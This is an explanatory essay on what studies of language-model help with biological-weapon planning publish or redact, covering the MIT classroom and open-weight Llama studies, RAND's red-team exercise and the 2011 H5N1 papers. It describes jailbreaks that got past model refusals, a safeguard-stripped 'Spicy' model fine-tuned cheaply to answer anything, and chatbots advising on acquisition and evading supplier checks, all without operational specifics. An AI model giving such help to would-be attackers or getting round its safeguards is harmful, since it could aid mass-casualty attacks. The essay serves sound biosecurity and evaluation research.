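# Redaction in published studies of language-model help with biological misuse

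## What the studies measure and what they can withhold

Redaction means leaving out or masking part of a document before publication, whether or not the text marks the gap. It has become common in studies that test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help people obtain biological weapons. Universities, the American research institute RAND, AI developers and government institutes have run such tests since 2023. The first to raise the question of what to publish was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year.

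To show that a model gives dangerous help, researchers have to obtain that help, record it and ask experts to grade it. The resulting record might help an attacker, but readers need at least some of it to judge the study. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that AI companies cite test results to support important claims about how risky a model is, but that many of the companies' reports lack the detail readers need to assess those claims.

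### Uplift, controls and attackers

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a language model than without one. Suppose researchers measure it with a baking test. They give forty people who have never baked the same written protocol for a sourdough loaf and a day to follow it, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The first group, called the internet-only control, may search the web but may not use a language model. The second group may use both the web and a chatbot. Judges who do not know which group baked each loaf then score the loaves against a rubric, a list of the points available for features such as crust and crumb. If the control group averages 40 points out of 100 and the chatbot group averages 55, the uplift is 15 points.

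The studies need a control group because people can already learn a lot from the web. If a chatbot turns a novice into a passable baker but a search engine would have done the same, the chatbot has added nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on what the control group can access. Keeping the groups separate is harder now that search engines show AI-written answers above their links. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits those answers. They also logged all model use on the study's own platform, but they concede that someone could have used a chatbot elsewhere.

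Their novices worked for up to 13 hours on biology problems that needed a computer but no laboratory. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them. On one of the eight sets of tasks, however, the control group scored 0.582 and the model group 0.534, which the researchers consider statistically similar. They suspect this happened because they had given every participant in that set the key reading at the start, leaving the models less to add.

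In a red-team exercise, people play the part of an attacker to see what a system would give them. In a harmless example, a player poses as a rival who wants to copy a bakery's secret cake, spends some days with a chatbot and hands in a plan. Experts grade the plan without anyone baking the cake. The exercise can also have a control group. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in a comment to the US standards agency NIST, describe exercises at RAND and OpenAI in which players of differing skill sought a model's help with a hypothetical attack, and researchers compared the risk with an "internet-only" baseline.

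A trial with test questions gives researchers answer sheets and scores, most of them unremarkable, while a red-team exercise produces many attack plans and the conversations that led to them.

### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, a chatbot's confident but false answer is not an information hazard in this sense, although an expert's explanation of its errors may well be one.

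Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by what one person passes to another, and three of his types are relevant to the studies. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs; sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known".

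He argues that publication can direct an adversary's attention. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search widely for one that suits him. Publishing a list of the most worrying possibilities shortens that search, and the better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to the other side. The usual defence of printing a detail, that anybody could look it up, therefore answers only part of the objection, because a detail that adds no data may still direct the reader to the facts that matter among a million available ones.

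Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He catalogues the harms of knowledge but expressly declines to weigh them against its benefits, so his typology cannot settle what a given study should print.

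Zhang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what to publish. They acknowledge in their impact statement that the paper creates an attention hazard, since its main finding is that novices with chatbots can reach or pass expert scores on some tasks. They published it because they thought concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards, but they left out operational detail. They included the finding that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which is informative to regulators and to people with bad intentions.

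### What a study can keep back

Researchers can withhold nine kinds of material, each with its own price.

- Agent names: leaving out which pathogen or toxin the participants worked on avoids singling out promising candidates, but the reader can no longer tell whether the test concerned a grave threat or a minor one.
- Step lists: instructions are the plainest data hazard of all, and without them an outside biologist cannot check whether the procedure would have worked.
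- Acquisition routes: silence about ways of getting hold of an agent or its ingredients keeps weak points in the controls from people who would use them, while the reader has to take on trust that the route was real.
- Transcripts: the record of what a tester typed and what the model answered may contain both hazardous content and a worked example of how to extract it; a reader without it cannot see how much of the help came from the model and how much from a tester who already knew what to ask.
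- Prompts: withholding the testers' instructions to the model avoids teaching others how to get round its safeguards, but then a poor result may reflect a weak model or merely weak questioning.
- The model's identity: anonymity avoids steering an attacker to the most helpful product, and it stops anyone from repeating the test or finding out whether the version tested had its safeguards switched on.
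- Tasks: a set of test questions can double as a list of the hard parts of making a weapon, yet only the questions show whether a test resembles dangerous work or is at all difficult.
- Rubrics: a marking scheme records what a good answer contains, so keeping it back avoids supplying corrections to a faulty plan; the reader then cannot tell whether the experts rewarded workable plans or fluent writing.
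- Raw scores: results for each person and question could reveal the stage at which models help most, but without them nobody outside can recompute the averages or the study's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

The case for withholding is much stronger for some details than for others. McCaslin and colleagues list acquisition, the critical parts of an attack and little-known facts about particular pathogens as examples of details that could present a security risk. They want reports to give the exact model version, the summary scores with their margins of error and at least a brief description of the rubric.

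Publishing scores, in particular, poses little risk and can clarify a good deal. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but the interval they give with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The accuracies themselves, about 5% for the control group and 17% for novices with models, differ by a factor of roughly 3.4. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the paper reports the accuracies as well as the ratio. Averages may also be the wrong measure, as McCaslin and colleagues explain, because one highly dangerous answer may matter more than a hundred harmless ones. They therefore expect a test's highest score to be informative alongside its mean.

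### Four ways of withholding

Masking covers some of the words in a passage and leaves the rest in place. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example, a test question about modifying a pathogen together with a high-scoring answer. They hide the pathogen, the property and the method, but tell the reader that four protocol steps of about 600 words are missing and that the question is at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Masking has the drawback that Bostrom describes, because it also shows where the valuable part is.

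Summarising replaces the material with a general description. A summary of the baking test might mention that participants "prepared and shaped an enriched dough" but omit the quantities. Summarising makes the omission less noticeable, so readers can't easily tell how much is missing or whether the description is fair.

Some researchers publish only totals: averages, percentages and differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues describe their paper as focused on aggregated results. This protects well against data hazards, because nobody can use a percentage as an instruction. But an average of 55 points for the chatbot group could come from twenty middling scores or from a few very high scores among many failures, and in a study of weapons those few high scores would be the most important result.

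Under managed access, researchers show the withheld material to vetted people under agreed conditions. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), several AI developers already share many details of their tests with chosen outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues propose extending this practice by having developers give any sensitive details left out of a report to an independent party and publish that party's statement about them. The public still can't see the details and has to trust the examiner instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the examiner is competent and free to object.

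### The avian influenza papers

Biologists had argued over the same choice more than a decade earlier. In the autumn of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished manuscripts. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had written one for *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had written the other for *Nature*. Both groups had altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model transmission among humans.

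The board wanted the details of the H5N1 studies shared only under managed access. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The request was not binding, and the government said it was working on a secure channel for people with a legitimate need. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the move unprecedented. All 23 board members had voted for the recommendation, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). The researchers and journals agreed, though *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for supplying the missing parts to every responsible scientist who requested them for their work.

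According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the expected gains for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk. The board also worried that full publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses and so make an accidental release more likely, a concern that Butler and Ledford also report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The ordinary norm of science favored open publication, which *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* says gives others access to the methods and a chance to replicate the results. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for the papers to be published in full.

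The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority judged that the revised texts would not enable misuse in the near term and that the findings could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health. The majority still wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out any further information that would enable the creation of a more dangerous virus.

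The six dissenters thought Fouchier's manuscript still gave directly usable information. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time and might waste effort on laboratory mutations that would never arise in nature. *Gain-of-Function Research* collects the arguments of later critics, who added that vaccines prepared against the laboratory strains might be of little use against a natural one.

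The reversal was only partly due to changed judgements of risk. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board had found it could not make redaction work, because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to those who needed them and no agency would take the job on. The board wrote of a "critical need" for such a mechanism and of the legal questions in its way. Redaction may be easier to manage for studies of chatbots. Influenza laboratories in many countries wanted the missing methods for their own work, whereas a reader of an uplift study mostly wants to know whether the conclusion is sound, which a few trusted examiners could establish.

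Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to stop either paper. Shortly after the March meeting, the US government adopted a policy for reviewing proposals for federally funded work with 15 high-consequence pathogens and toxins, so that officials could assess the risks before there was a manuscript to redact.

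## The MIT classroom exercise and the open-weight follow-up

The first researchers to publish on chatbots and biological weapons had kept few records, so they had much less to cut than the influenza researchers, whose complete manuscripts were the subject of an argument over what to remove. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported what students on an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future learned in one hour.

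### The classroom exercise

The students had no relevant training in the life sciences, though they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. They worked in three groups of three to four people, and anyone with graduate-level training in science sat out. Each group shared one computer and could use GPT-4 (up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source chatbots. The groups had an hour to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found and how much work the prompts had needed, and the paper is based on those reports.

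The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined ways of making or obtaining them, and gave advice on getting round suppliers' checks and coping without laboratory skills. They offered most of this freely. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. The third group met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues name all four viruses and outline the advice on acquisition, but they give no laboratory instructions of their own. They wrote some of the more specific passages themselves. In one, they add a technical obstacle that the chatbots had overlooked. In another, they work through an example of how an attacker might deceive a supplier, to argue for a safeguard against it. Cutting the chatbots' answers would not have removed either passage.

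The paper has no transcripts, systematic list of prompts or scores. It describes the exercise as "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments with replicate prompts and detailed records". This problem differs from redaction because managed access can't give outsiders records that nobody made. The paper also reports what "the chatbots" advised without saying which model gave each answer, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4 or a much weaker program produced the worrying answers.

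Readers also cannot tell how much of the help came from chatbots, because the students could use search engines on their own devices throughout. Without an internet-only control, the exercise could not measure uplift. The three groups worked separately, and their results are reasonable evidence that people without training could get chatbots to discuss these subjects with little resistance.

### Unlikely pandemics as a reason to publish

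Soice and colleagues explain their decision to publish in two sentences of their methods section. They found the results concerning enough to publish so that others could address the vulnerability. They judged that revealing it was a "tolerable risk" because none of the accessible viruses they discussed was likely to cause a pandemic, even if released deliberately. They called for outside testing of large models before release, the removal of the most dangerous publications from training data, and checks by every supplier on every order of synthetic DNA. Arguing for universal checks would be hard without mentioning that the existing ones have gaps.

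This argument is fairly good for the names of the viruses. Experts already counted all four among the leading threats, and the paper explains why each would probably disappoint an attacker. But the argument depends heavily on the word "accessible". The paper states that one of the four would certainly cause a pandemic if released, and treats it as safe to discuss only because a non-scientist could not make it. That could change if the work becomes easier.

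The low probability also has to be weighed against how many people could die. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors estimate that releasing another of the four viruses would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic and a tenth of its historical fatality rate. This implies about twenty million deaths if a pandemic did start. If publication raised the chance of one such release by one in a thousand, it would add a thousand expected deaths. Whether the risk was tolerable therefore depends mostly on how many more people would attempt an attack, which the authors do not estimate.

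The argument is a much weaker justification for printing advice on acquisition. Weak points in suppliers' checks are mostly not specific to one virus, so an attacker could exploit them to obtain a different agent, including one that scientists describe years later. Soice and colleagues warn that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", and they think it virtually certain that scientists will find ways to engineer new ones. If they are right, the acquisition advice will still be in print when the reassurance about the four viruses is no longer enough.

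The authors had a better defence for those passages, which was that keeping quiet had not fixed the problem and public alarm might. They note that the need for universal checks had been well known since 2006 and that many companies still did not screen their orders. But publishing also created an attention hazard, because the paper soon reached people who had never heard of the problem. By mid-June, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) had repeated the gist of the acquisition advice for a general audience.

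In the same article, Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the exercise, opposed sharing complete genome sequences of new viruses because doing so would give "blueprints" to extremists. His two positions are compatible, since a genome sequence is a data hazard and the paper mostly raised an attention hazard, but he seems to have worried considerably more about data hazards.

The publicity also had the effect the authors wanted. According to Science|Business, two US senators cited the study when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to look into the risk of AI-made biological weapons. But much of the coverage left out the paper's caveats. Soice and colleagues had written that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". The Decoder ran the opposite as its headline, *Chatbots allow people with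 no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, and its article does not mention the missing control group. The abstract is partly responsible, because it extrapolates from an hour's conversation to wide access for people with "little or no laboratory training".

The press covered the theme so often that Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) described headlines generally as giving the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious actor.

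### The open-weight study

In October 2023 Soice and Esvelt released a second study with seven new colleagues, this time with written records and an explicit policy on what to withhold. The study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), was about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

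The researchers recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave each of them one to three hours to find out how to obtain and release a particular virus from a past pandemic. The participants played terrorists who were open about their intentions. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's model, then the largest with public weights. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the researchers had then tuned it further on virology papers.

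The researchers used openly malicious prompts to simulate how a well-safeguarded future model would respond. They expected such a model to refuse any dangerous request, however cleverly disguised. Llama-2 could not do that, but it could refuse a request from a self-declared terrorist, so the Base version would behave roughly like the future model. The Spicy version would then show how much protection remained after the safeguards were removed.

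The Base version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics. All but one of the participants found the Spicy version much more helpful. This comparison of the two versions is the soundest part of the study, although only 11 of the 17 participants were openly malicious throughout, as instructed. Gopal and colleagues estimated that the tuning that removed the safeguards cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model.

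The evidence on weapons is harder to interpret. No participant gathered everything needed for any of the routes the researchers had in mind, although one came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for a person with the right laboratory skills. The researchers questioned the Spicy model themselves about what participants had missed, and they report that it could supply every missing item if asked correctly. They also report that it could lead a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its false answers. But the researchers had already drawn up the routes, so they knew which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Participants lacked that knowledge and lost considerable time to facts and references that the models had made up.

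This study also had no internet-only control. Every participant had both versions of the model and could search the web, so the design can show what removing the safeguards changes, but not what the model adds to a search engine.

### What the second paper masked

Gopal and colleagues considered disclosure before choosing the task. They write that it would be "recklessly irresponsible" to make a likely mass killer easier to obtain, and they picked a virus that chatbots readily name but that immunity in today's population would probably stop. This was an improvement on the classroom exercise, in which the chatbots chose the viruses and the researchers assessed the danger afterwards. Gopal and colleagues put the chance that their virus would fail to spread at about 95%, based on conversations with numerous virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists that readers cannot check.

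The open-weight follow-up also argues, as the first paper did not, that terrorists are unlikely to commit significant resources to a virus that will probably fail. This at least addresses how many people would try. But it assumes a well-informed, rational attacker, and someone who got the idea from a newspaper might be neither.

The researchers chose a low-risk virus but still masked the routes to acquiring it. They had privately written out several routes, turned the key information for each into a checklist, and scored the participants' chat logs against it. The published figure shows the layout of the routes and how many participants found each item, but hides what the items were, "to avoid outlining acquisition paths that may not be obvious". They would not have needed to hide the items if choosing an unpromising virus were enough to make acquisition advice harmless. Four months earlier,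 Soice and Esvelt had relied on the argument that it was enough when they described acquisition in outline.

The text contains six pairs of answers in which the Base version refuses and the Spicy version agrees. Most of the Spicy answers break off just as the substance begins. They show that the model was willing to help but not whether its help was any good, so they adequately support the claim about safeguards but provide very little support for the claim about weapons. The masking was also uneven, since the text includes an apparently complete answer on how to avoid the authorities' attention and participants' summaries that list the kinds of advice they received.

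According to a closing statement headed "Information hazard policy", the authors selected the printed answers and left out the detailed chat logs to avoid spreading information that could cause significant harm and "is not readily available elsewhere". Readers with legitimate interests may ask the corresponding author, Esvelt, for further logs, and he decides case by case. This simple form of managed access is more than the first study could offer. Its weakness is that the person whose conclusions need checking chooses who may check them, whereas McCaslin and colleagues would have an independent party decide.

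Esvelt has since followed a similar practice. In 2026, according to MIT Media Lab, he shared some chatbot conversations and withheld others that he felt were too dangerous.

### Too much detail or too little evidence

The two papers drew opposite objections, one of which is that they advertised routes to harm. In a more general argument about chatbots and biological weapons, Steph Batalis of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested refining the publication policies for dual-use research, meaning work that can serve both good and harmful ends. The classroom paper is open to this objection because it outlined weaknesses and added its authors' own examples. Its authors replied with the low-risk argument. The second paper is less open to the objection because it hid the routes, though it still revealed that several existed and that a chatbot could supply the pieces.

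The other objection is that the papers gave the public reason for alarm but no way to check whether it was justified. The blogger 1a3orn argued this at length in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after following every citation on biological risk in an influential policy paper about open models. 1a3orn reports that most of the scientific support traced back to the classroom exercise, which other policy papers also cited. Yet Soice and colleagues never discuss how much of their material a novice could have found without a chatbot. After a handful of searches, 1a3orn believes most of it is easy to find.

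1a3orn proposes that such research should show both that models provide information people can't easily get by other means and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Neither MIT paper shows the first. On the second, Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that an average person lacks the laboratory know-how, which takes years to acquire, to turn a chatbot's advice into anything real. Neither study tested this claim, since neither asked anyone to do laboratory work.

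Gopal and colleagues anticipated the comparison with search engines. They write that they never claimed models provide otherwise unattainable information, only that models make it quicker to understand a subject and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people act on what looks feasible. 1a3orn answers that somebody could once have written the same paragraph about Google and printed journals, and few people would have concluded that search engines should be illegal. I think this is a fair criticism of the paper's evidence. It weakens the forecast less, because a model that works like a patient tutor may help a novice in ways that a list of links does not.

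Some readers objected that the researchers had trained the Spicy model on virology papers and then blamed it for knowing virology. In response, the researchers added a statement to the second version of the paper, from November 2023, that this extra training made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn complained that the paper contains no experiment to support the statement. A co-author who posts on the forum LessWrong as "a g" replied that the team had been able to assess the point. That may well be true, but the paper doesn't include the assessment, which could have been reported as a few scores without revealing anything dangerous.

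Beneath the essay, one of the paper's authors conceded that a comparison with Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". The author also agreed that the paper does not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but maintained that the main point about future models still stood.

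The same author said that the team was considering adding a control group after the fact, and that this might be possible because the paper had left out most of the details of acquisition. If the paper had printed the routes, new participants could have read the answers there. Any hints they did pick up from it would improve the control group's results and make the models look less useful, which would bias the comparison against the paper's conclusion.

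Without a control or transcripts, readers had to judge the researchers instead of the results, and 1a3orn looked at their funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about risks from AI, had supported much of the research in the chain of citations. It had also funded the second MIT study, which came out while 1a3orn was writing and was not part of that chain. 1a3orn offered an innocent explanation, that the design of the experiments had an unfortunate oversight, and a less innocent one, that the funder got the conclusion it wanted. A commenter at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the funder almost never asked for specific work.

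Other studies had the same problem. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), most past studies of misuse, in biosecurity and several other fields, did not clearly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what closed models or web search already allow. When researchers did make this comparison, the chatbots of 2023 looked less alarming than the MIT papers had suggested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) refers to early studies in which people with only the internet obtained weapons-related information at similar rates to people who also had AI.

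The forecast about later models has been more accurate, judging by how novices performed in Zhang and colleagues' study, although those novices did not try to acquire anything.

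## RAND's attack-planning exercise

Unlike the two MIT studies, RAND's red-team exercise had an internet-only control, and its participants worked for weeks instead of hours. RAND published an interim report in October 2023, which contained examples of the models' output, and a final report in January 2024, which added scores. The press drew nearly opposite conclusions from the two reports.

### Examples before results

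Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest wrote the interim report mainly to explain their method. They did not yet have results comparing the teams, so their preliminary findings described what the models had written. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which preserves part of RAND's web page for the report, the models produced no explicit instructions for making a weapon but gave guidance that could help someone plan an attack. On that page, RAND left the practical effect of such text to future research.

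RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter item from the day after publication, opens its account of the findings with two requests the players had made, one about acquiring and spreading an agent and the other about a pretext for acquisition. It puts the caveat last, but states plainly that nobody yet knew whether the models posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online.

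Fast Company Middle East wrote that of all the warnings about AI, this one "might be the most disturbing". Gizmodo's coverage was more careful. It quoted the caveat and pointed out that RAND had not disclosed the models, though it also repeated the examples. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine, but its user would still have to do the hard laboratory work.

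In October, RAND in effect published the more hazardous part of its evidence but left out the scores, which were harmless and which readers needed to interpret it.

### Twelve teams and four scenarios

The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), has the same main title as the interim one. It describes an exercise with 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in teams of three. Twelve main teams played malicious groups in four scenarios, which featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. Each scenario specified the attackers' aims, target and resources.

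Three main teams worked on each scenario. All three had the internet, and two also had a language model, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND assigned the teams at random. It suggested that each team include a strategist and people with experience in biology and in language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, after which the team submitted a written plan. Nobody tried to carry out any part of a plan, so the exercise did not test laboratory skill.

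Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained it, the expert who gave the highest replied, and everyone scored the plan again after a discussion. Two of the eight were RAND researchers and two had links to Gryphon, so half the judges had ties to the organisations that had supplied the players.

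The main measure, viability, is the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, lower than the 3.0 of a plan that scores 3 on both, although both plans' scores average 3. The researchers chose this measure because an attack needs both parts to work.

### A drop of 0.22 points

RAND printed the viability score of every team. The scores of the main teams were:

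| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the control teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 below them, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan from either group reached the part of the scale that RAND labelled satisfactory.

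The exercise had too few teams to find a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, so a model that improved plans by half a point would probably have gone unnoticed. Applied to the printed scores, Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages when the groups may differ in spread, reproduces RAND's p-value and gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.25 to +0.80. The data are therefore compatible with models making the plans considerably worse or improving them by most of a point.

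The same calculation suggests that RAND somewhat overestimated its study's ability to detect a difference. A gap of about 1.0 would only just be significant, so the exercise would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. RAND also says that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams, but the printed scores imply about sixteen times as many with the usual two-sided test.

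The separate scores for biology and operations are a little less reassuring than the combined ones. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the control teams on operations (p = 0.14) and 0.50 lower on biology (p = 0.68). The operations difference is the largest advantage for either model in the study. RAND warns that it may be random variation, which is quite likely with four teams on each side. RAND also reports finding no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the advantage came from the model.

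Users' opinions of a model were a poor guide to how much it helped them. In the first scenario, the team with LLM B told RAND that it had got the information it needed, but it then received the lowest score of the twelve. This is a reason to be cautious about the participants' preference for the Spicy model in Gopal and colleagues' study.

### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and they note that they did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. But elsewhere they conclude without qualification that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. A null result from twelve teams is not enough to establish that, though the low scores and the players' complaints give it some support.

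RAND made the stronger claim in its publicity. Another newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), states that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes a similar sentence from the final report and its press release and suggests that it may overstate the results, because the exercise tested only the ability to write a plan. He also points out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

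The trade site DailyAI (2024) went further, presenting the result as confirmation of LeCun's view and summing it up as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google". The same article mentions that RAND had not named the models it used, so its author could not have known whether ChatGPT was one of them.

The examples RAND published in October, without a comparison, alarmed many readers. The comparison it published in January reassured many, despite wide margins of error. RAND included caveats both times and reported the margins of error, but most readers learned of the work through a headline or a newsletter, so the caveats in the reports did little to inform them.

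### The late team of jailbreak specialists

Three further teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. RAND added one of them after noticing that the main teams had trouble getting useful help. Its members used LLM B and were skilled at jailbreaking, but had no experience in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Walsh notes that this was almost double the average of the main teams that had models in the same scenario.

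This team's score is not quite comparable with the others, which weakens it as evidence that safeguards were hiding a dangerous capability. The team started and finished late. Only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from each of the team's two component scores gives a viability of 4.74, which would put it behind the best team with LLM A.

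RAND examined the team's chat logs, interviewed its members, and concluded that their jailbreaking skill had not influenced the result. It attributed the result to their diligent reading during the exercise. That may be correct, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see the logs or the plan. They also can't compare the team with similar people who had only the internet, because RAND did not include such a team.

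The other two additional teams had the same gap. Their members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they finished last and third from last. A chatbot might be expected to help novices most. These teams wrote poor plans, but the control group had no novices, so the scores don't show whether the plans would have been even worse without a model. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. This weakens the study as a measurement of uplift, because differences between teams of three people can easily hide the model's effect.

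### What RAND left out

Mouton and colleagues describe their disclosure policy in general terms. They wanted to give enough information for academic and policy discussions without disclosing details "that could empower malicious actors". They used no classified information, and participants needed no security clearance, so the redactions reflect the researchers' own judgement rather than secrecy law. They explain two of their omissions but not the others.

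The researchers explain in a footnote why they did not name the models. They were studying the threat from language models in general and did not want individual examples to foster misconceptions about "the inherent risk or quality of any given model". This is a concern about fairness to particular products. They do not mention in the footnote that naming the models could steer an attacker to the most helpful one. Elsewhere they thank the AI laboratories and industry partners that gave them secure access. Anonymity may well have made this access easier to arrange, though the researchers do not say that anyone asked for anonymity.

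Leaving the models unnamed is understandable for single quotations, since one bad answer proves little about a model. It is less so for the study's results. The strength of a general claim about language models that rests on two of them depends on which two were chosen, and readers cannot judge that choice without knowing the models. Walsh argues that future evaluators should name the models they use, so that others can check whether different models give different answers.

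LLM A refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the web, while LLM B answered more readily but its users had to check the answers. Mouton and colleagues observe that the two models' safeguards appeared to differ significantly. A weak score for LLM A might therefore mean that the model had little relevant knowledge or that its developer had trained it to refuse, and the second explanation would be much less reassuring about a version with the safeguards removed. The exact name and version would have helped readers decide between these explanations. The excerpts aren't even labeled A or B, so a reader can't match a troubling answer to the scores of the teams that used that model.

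Unlike the report on the 2023 exercise, a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), names the models tested: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Brent and McKelvey conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They base this on dialogues with the models and on historical cases, not on a comparison between teams, and their models were about a year newer than those in the 2023 exercise. The two RAND publications can therefore both be right. Because the later paper names its models, readers can date its claim and compare it with other tests of the same models.

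RAND also rewrote the prompts printed above the excerpts, to avoid revealing how the players had got past the safeguards. This is the easiest of its redactions to defend, because an attacker could use a working jailbreak on many subjects, and policymakers don't need it to understand the result. But rewriting a prompt, unlike omitting it, can make it look as if the model answered a simple request straight away, even where it had at first refused. RAND states in the text that the prompts are sanitised and that one of the answers required a jailbreak, so a careful reader won't be misled, but someone who sees only a copied figure could be.

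RAND cut three of the four excerpts short, marking where text is missing but not how much. McCaslin and colleagues' masked example gives more information about the amount removed.

RAND published none of the plans. Publishing fifteen plans for biological attacks would be hard to justify, even if all of them were flawed, because an expert's comments on a flawed plan would make it much easier to write a better one. Without the plans, readers know how badly each one failed but not why. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that two plans can both score 4.00 in biology for very different reasons. Walsh thinks a systematic comparison of the plans' content could help to identify safeguards. RAND could perhaps have published a coarse version of this comparison, such as how many plans failed mainly on biology and how many on operations, without describing any individual fault.

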